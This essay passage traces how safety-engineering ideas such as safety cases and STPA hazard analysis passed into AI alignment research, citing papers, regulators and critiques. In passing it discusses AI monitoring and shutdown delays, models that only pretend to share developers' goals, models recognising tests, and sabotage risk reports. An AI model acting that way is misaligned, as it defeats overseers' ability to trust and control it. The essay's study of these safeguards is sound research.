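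The editors of Alignment Journal list ten subjects that they especially want to connect with alignment. The list includes statistical physics and moral philosophy but not safety engineering, though the editors say it isn't exhaustive. More importantly, they want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A safety case is nearly the opposite, since it argues that one system is safe for one use in one setting. The editors would also reject papers on attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, which might well have included IBM's. They would still welcome a theorem about when two monitors fail together.

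People from the alignment side of the workshop are helping to run the new venues, so engineers have at least a few familiar names to write to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-authored a paper at SafeAI 2023, is a senior editor and co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. Vincent Conitzer, who spoke at the same workshop, is an adviser. Jess Riedel, who built the 2020 database with Angelica Deibel, is one of two managing editors.

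The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is broader. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance* reports that more than 800 researchers and experts from 65 countries met in Paris in 2026 and discussed topics including independent oversight and verification. Attendance was more than ten times that of a typical AAAI workshop, but the figure doesn't show how many attendees were safety engineers, or whether they and the alignment researchers went to each other's talks.

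### Cause or symptom?

Separate venues were probably not the main cause of the gap, because SafeAI did little to close it even though it was held at a major AI conference, its papers were free, and alignment researchers helped run it. The Alignment Forum can't have started the division either, because its founders built it for an alignment community that was already more than a decade old.

Separate venues probably did more to keep the work from being read. Busy alignment researchers relied on a forum, a newsletter and a few trusted colleagues, and an engineering paper could reach any of these only if someone passed it on. Belfield did this for papers by people connected with SafeAI. If nobody passed a paper on at first, later bibliographies were likely to miss it too. Alignment researchers noticed no harm from missing these papers, so it was easy for them to keep relying on the same sources.

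## When engineering ideas did reach alignment research, how did they get there?

Alignment researchers seldom used papers from the engineering workshops, but some ideas from safety engineering did reach them. The best documented is the safety case, whose route is fairly easy to trace because the people who borrowed it cited their sources. Two leading AI companies have written it into their safety policies, and a British government institute has made it part of its research programme.

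### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In many industries, safety then meant following design rules. A rule might set the thickness of a pipe, and a plant complied if its pipes were thick enough, even if a badly placed pump could shake them loose. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to look for dangers themselves (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). A safety case makes the company responsible for finding the dangers and persuading someone else that it has dealt with them.

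Britain introduced safety case regulations for offshore installations in 1992 and for railways in 1994. Its Ministry of Defence requires safety cases for all the equipment it buys. Hospitals, owners of high-rise buildings and makers of self-driving cars later adopted safety cases too. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before a company may build or operate a facility.

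Alignment researchers borrowed safety cases from engineers, who had never fully agreed that they work. Buhl and colleagues found that most practitioners think they do, but that there is little empirical evidence. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, an official review warned of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is.

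Most of the borrowing began with two papers in 2024. Researchers and legislators had been asking AI companies for evidence of safety without explaining what it should look like. That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a six-step answer. Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent:

1. It describes the agent, the software and staff that monitor it, and the setting in which people will use it.
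2. It lists unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's parameters leaving the company's servers.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that thieves can't reach those servers.
4. It divides the whole system into smaller parts.
5. It argues that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. It argues the same about the parts in combination.

The company could argue that its AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

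In October, Buhl's team at the Centre for the Governance of AI explained how companies and regulators could use safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their account was closer to the engineers' and gave more attention to who would review a safety case.

The two papers show that the borrowed form, the safety case, left open how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues suggested, as an example, a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% while a system is in use, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues' sketch used a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a system in use for a year, the second limit is 10,000 times stricter. Both were only illustrations, but a company could write a well-organised safety case using either.

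### What the two papers cited

If the workshops had introduced alignment researchers to the safety case, we might expect the two reference lists to include workshop papers. The counts below are based on each entry's title and publication details. The figures for safety engineering are approximate because some entries on regulation could be either included in that category or left out.

| | Clymer and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues |
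|---|---|---|
| All references | 76, including one duplicate | 120 |
| Safety engineering and related regulation | about 14 | about 38 |
| Of these, standards, laws and guidance | about 6 | about 15 |
| Of these, labelled as workshop papers | 0 | 1 |

The one workshop paper, by Zarrin Langari and Tom Maibaum, comes from a 2013 meeting on assurance cases for software, six years before the first SafeAI. Buhl's team cited it for the criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. Clymer and colleagues often left out where a work appeared, so their reference list could include an unlabeled workshop paper, but none of the engineering works in it looks like one from SafeAI or the IEEE workshops.

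Both lists include the British nuclear regulator's safety principles, the standard for a common way of drawing safety cases, and the review of the Nimrod accident. Both also include a 2016 comparison of safety cases in six British industries, which Clymer and colleagues used to introduce the concept. Ibrahim Habli of York co-wrote that comparison and, ten years later, the engineers' main criticism of how alignment researchers had used safety cases.

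Buhl and colleagues cited some of the workshops' participants, but for other work. They cited Philip Koopman, who presented a paper at the first SafeAI, for a book on the safety of self-driving cars, and John McDermid, one of SafeAI's organisers, for a 2013 journal article. They evidently found these engineers worth reading, so a lack of interest in them doesn't explain why the list has no workshop papers.

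### How the idea became a research agenda

Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, adopted safety cases as a research topic in 2024. That November its researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. Its structure is based partly on templates that Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf and others wrote for autonomous vehicles in 2021. Bloomfield, an experienced safety engineer, also commented on the paper, so this part of the transfer included direct contact as well as published work.

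The institute's alignment team then used safety cases to choose research problems. In a talk in April 2025, Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explained how the team breaks a broad claim about safety into smaller ones that researchers can work on in parallel. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Pfau and Buhl wrote with two colleagues, applies this to supervising AI through debate between two systems. Among the claims that a developer would have to defend are:

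- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- As the system goes on learning in use, its error rate stays below a set limit.

The first claim calls for work on training, the second for theory about the game, and the third for ways to detect or prevent drift. If nobody can defend one of these claims, researchers know where the argument is weakest. Here an engineering idea helped shape an alignment agenda, because it affected which questions people worked on as well as how they presented the answers.

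According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing serious risks. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cited both of the 2024 papers when it defined safety cases. None of the alignment work on safety cases that Feakins's team surveyed had been through formal peer review. The idea spread through preprints, company policies and government reports, so it wasn't delayed by the slow publication that might have held back workshop papers.

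### What engineers think got lost

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, all of York, thought that alignment researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Their main complaint was that Clymer and colleagues had focused on whether to deploy a system, whereas engineers begin the safety argument before they build anything and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. They pointed out that an aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made careful decisions along the way, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

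Suppose a company discovers just before release that its model can help people make biological weapons. At that point it can add filters or train the model to refuse such requests, but users may get around both. If the company had started its safety case before training, it would have had to consider removing the most dangerous material from the training data. It might still have needed filters, but they would have had less to block.

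This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues better than Buhl and colleagues, who advised developers to sketch a safety case while planning a training run and to keep updating it after release. The York researchers acknowledged that Buhl's team had covered this briefly. They also objected when researchers at the AI Security Institute suggested a separate safety case for the first stage of training. They said it would split up an argument that ought to cover the whole system. But writing a separate case would at least make a company think about safety before training, and the company could add it to the full argument later.

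Another complaint was about "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators read these alongside safety cases, and the *International AI Safety Report* cited the suggestion. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers had originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. Risk cases could still be useful for AI, since a second team assigned to argue that a system is dangerous might catch errors that the first team would rather not see. But anyone proposing them should know why the ministry rejected them.

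### A missing argument

One of the York team's examples appears to be a minor objection about notation. Goemans and colleagues organised their template into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is something like a test result or a written procedure, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

The claim in question, labelled C2.2, is that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any already known. Three kinds of evidence support it:

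- The developer monitors how people use the system and watches for new threats.
- It has a procedure for revising the safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk.
- It has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

Feakins and colleagues objected that the evidence supports the claim directly, with no argument in between. Trying to write the argument shows why this matters. The evidence is about how the developer would react to a novel attack, so it can't show that there is no risk of one. At best it supports a narrower claim, that the developer would stop a novel attack before it did unacceptable harm. That claim is true only if

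time to notice + time to respond < time until unacceptable harm

Suppose the developer needs three days to notice an attack and one day to take the system offline, but the attack does unacceptable harm within two days. The claim would still be false even if the monitoring and both procedures worked as written. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't take every copy offline.

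Goemans and colleagues recognized much of this. They noted that the claim might fail because harm could come faster than monitoring could catch it, and because companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. But they left both problems for a fuller safety case to solve. Their reasoning was therefore better than their diagram, though a hurried executive might look only at the diagram.

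### Does frontier AI need its own kind of safety case?

Goemans and colleagues answered the general charge of departing from engineering practice by writing that older safety cases offered a basic method but didn't necessarily transfer well to frontier AI, which required "a tailored approach". Buhl and colleagues gave some reasons: nobody understands in detail how the models work, people can use them for almost anything, and experts disagree about how much assurance existing tests provide. Goemans's team left out a numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet measure reliably whether a frontier model met one.

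This is a good reason to use different evidence, but a weaker reason to start late. If a model might recognise tests, the test results become less convincing and a record of how the developer trained the model becomes more useful. The York researchers' own example divides the top claim, that a system won't have a catastrophic impact, by type of danger, including a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It then divides the argument about each danger into development, deployment and what happens afterwards. That structure is traditional, but much of the evidence comes from alignment research.

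They also had a practical reason to defend the traditional form. The 2024 papers recommended safety cases partly because other industries use them. If the AI version dropped every technique those industries rely on, their experience would no longer be a reason to trust it.

### Safety cases or risk reports?

Some alignment researchers doubted that AI companies should put so much effort into safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety would distort their thinking, especially since the company would want the result to make it look good and probably wouldn't stop if they couldn't make the case. Greenblatt thought it would be better for companies to publish risk reports, which would collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents,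 broken commitments and employees' views. Outside experts would review the reports and check what the company had removed before publication.

Greenblatt also gave the best reply, which is that developers should carry the burden of proof, and that they can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. If a company has to prove that its model is safe and can't, the natural conclusion is that it should stop, but if it only has to report the evidence, a thin report may look reassuring.

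Greenblatt agreed about the burden of proof but expected companies to respond with bad safety cases, and doubted that the criticism "that safety case was poorly done" would move anyone to act. Greenblatt thought companies might still write a safety case but should put it inside the risk report for others to criticise. One reader doubted that the document's name would make much difference, since people unwilling to describe a danger in a safety case would probably leave it out of a risk report too.

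The reader had a point, because the same company would write either document. Feakins and colleagues noted that engineers had long made much the same complaint about paper safety. They proposed building the safety case on a continuous search for hazards, which would require much of the evidence Greenblatt wanted. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what companies will do under pressure. Neither side had much direct evidence about AI companies, but the Nimrod review suggests that Greenblatt's worry is reasonable even in an industry with long experience of safety cases.

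Developers' practice in late 2026 is closer to Greenblatt's proposal, although few of their reports have all the outside review that Greenblatt wanted. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it published several more risk reports in 2026. One of these, a 104-page report that accompanied the third version of its safety policy, informed decisions about releasing models but did not automatically block a release. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used safety frameworks, system cards (the reports that accompany new models), risk reports and blog posts to reconstruct how a typical developer manages risk.

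Published safety cases for frontier AI are mostly sketches, templates and arguments about a single danger. No leading developer appears to have published a complete one covering all of a model's serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but a framework describes a company's general plan, while a safety case has to show that the plan is good enough for a particular system.

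### A second import: hazard analysis

Alignment researchers have also borrowed methods for finding hazards. The best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, which Roel Dobbe also used to criticise technical AI safety. Analysts use STPA to find accidents that can happen even if every component works. As *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out, they decide which losses to prevent, map who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, work out why those actions might happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

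Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. One loss they wanted to prevent was people losing control of the company's own software. One hazard was that the safeguards might not match what the model could do, and one unsafe action was shutting down the agent too late.

That can happen even when nothing breaks, because an alert may wait in a queue, or staff may spot the problem at once but need a manager's permission to act. The team also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast agents work. An agent that made a change every ten seconds could make 180 changes in that time.

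The second method, which checks an early description of a system for gaps, showed that public documents named someone with the authority to expand an agent's use but nobody with the authority to restrict it. The company might well have such a person, but outsiders couldn't tell.

The third method looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. An agent writes code and tests, engineers approve them, and the agent later uses them as a guide to how the company does things. If the agent keeps making the same subtle mistake, the mistake gradually becomes part of the tests that should catch it. Testing the model before release wouldn't reveal this, because the problem develops only as people use it.

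STPA and the method for early descriptions worked with little adaptation, which supports the York researchers' view that engineering methods can transfer. The third method needed more adaptation because it assumes that machines behave predictably. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, so it is weakest in the situation that worries alignment researchers most. Carlucci and colleagues had set aside HAZOP, which McDermid's team had suggested adapting for AI, partly because of this weakness, but the method they chose turned out to share it. They had no access to a real company's records, and they presented their results as possible hazards that a company should check. No developer is yet known to have changed its practice because of these results.

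The work began in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs people new to the field with mentors. The team learned the methods from an STPA handbook, a thesis and other published guides, and got comments from Simon Mylius, who had already applied STPA to frontier AI. They later presented the results at an ICML workshop on AI governance, but by then they had already learned the engineering ideas from publications and individual researchers.

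### Who carried the ideas?

Regulators, a government institute and individual researchers visibly brought more engineering ideas to alignment research than the engineering workshops did. Regulators and standards bodies wrote much of what the 2024 papers cited, and the AI Security Institute gave researchers a reason to develop the idea of safety cases. It probably helped that the institute belonged to a government whose regulators had relied on safety cases for decades. Bloomfield and Mylius helped with particular papers.

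The workshops' influence is harder to see, but some of the people they brought together later contributed to two 2025 documents on AI safety. Richard Mallah and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both helped to organise SafeAI, were among the many people who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. McDermid contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. Yet according to Feakins and colleagues, both documents took their definition of a safety case from Clymer's and Buhl's papers. The engineers' idea therefore reached them through alignment and governance research, even though SafeAI's organisers were involved.

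The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also lists McDermid as a contributor, along with Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who both took part in SafeAI 2023. The contributor list doesn't show who wrote which part or how they came to be invited. McDermid had been publishing on safety cases long before SafeAI, so the report's organisers could easily have found him without it.

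Relying on these two examples favours ideas that leave a written record. If an engineer at SafeAI had persuaded an alignment researcher to look for common causes of failure, no reference list would show it. SafeAI last met 13 months before the first of the 2024 papers, so one of the authors could also have first heard of safety cases there and looked up the standards later, though only the authors could confirm this.

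By 2024, people had begun trying to work out what to ask of AI companies. Buhl and most of Buhl's co-authors worked on governance, and one of Clymer's co-authors was at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Reading about how Britain regulates nuclear plants is a normal part of that kind of work. An alignment researcher trying to fix a reward function in 2019 had much less reason to read about it, even if the engineer who could have explained it was speaking at the same workshop.
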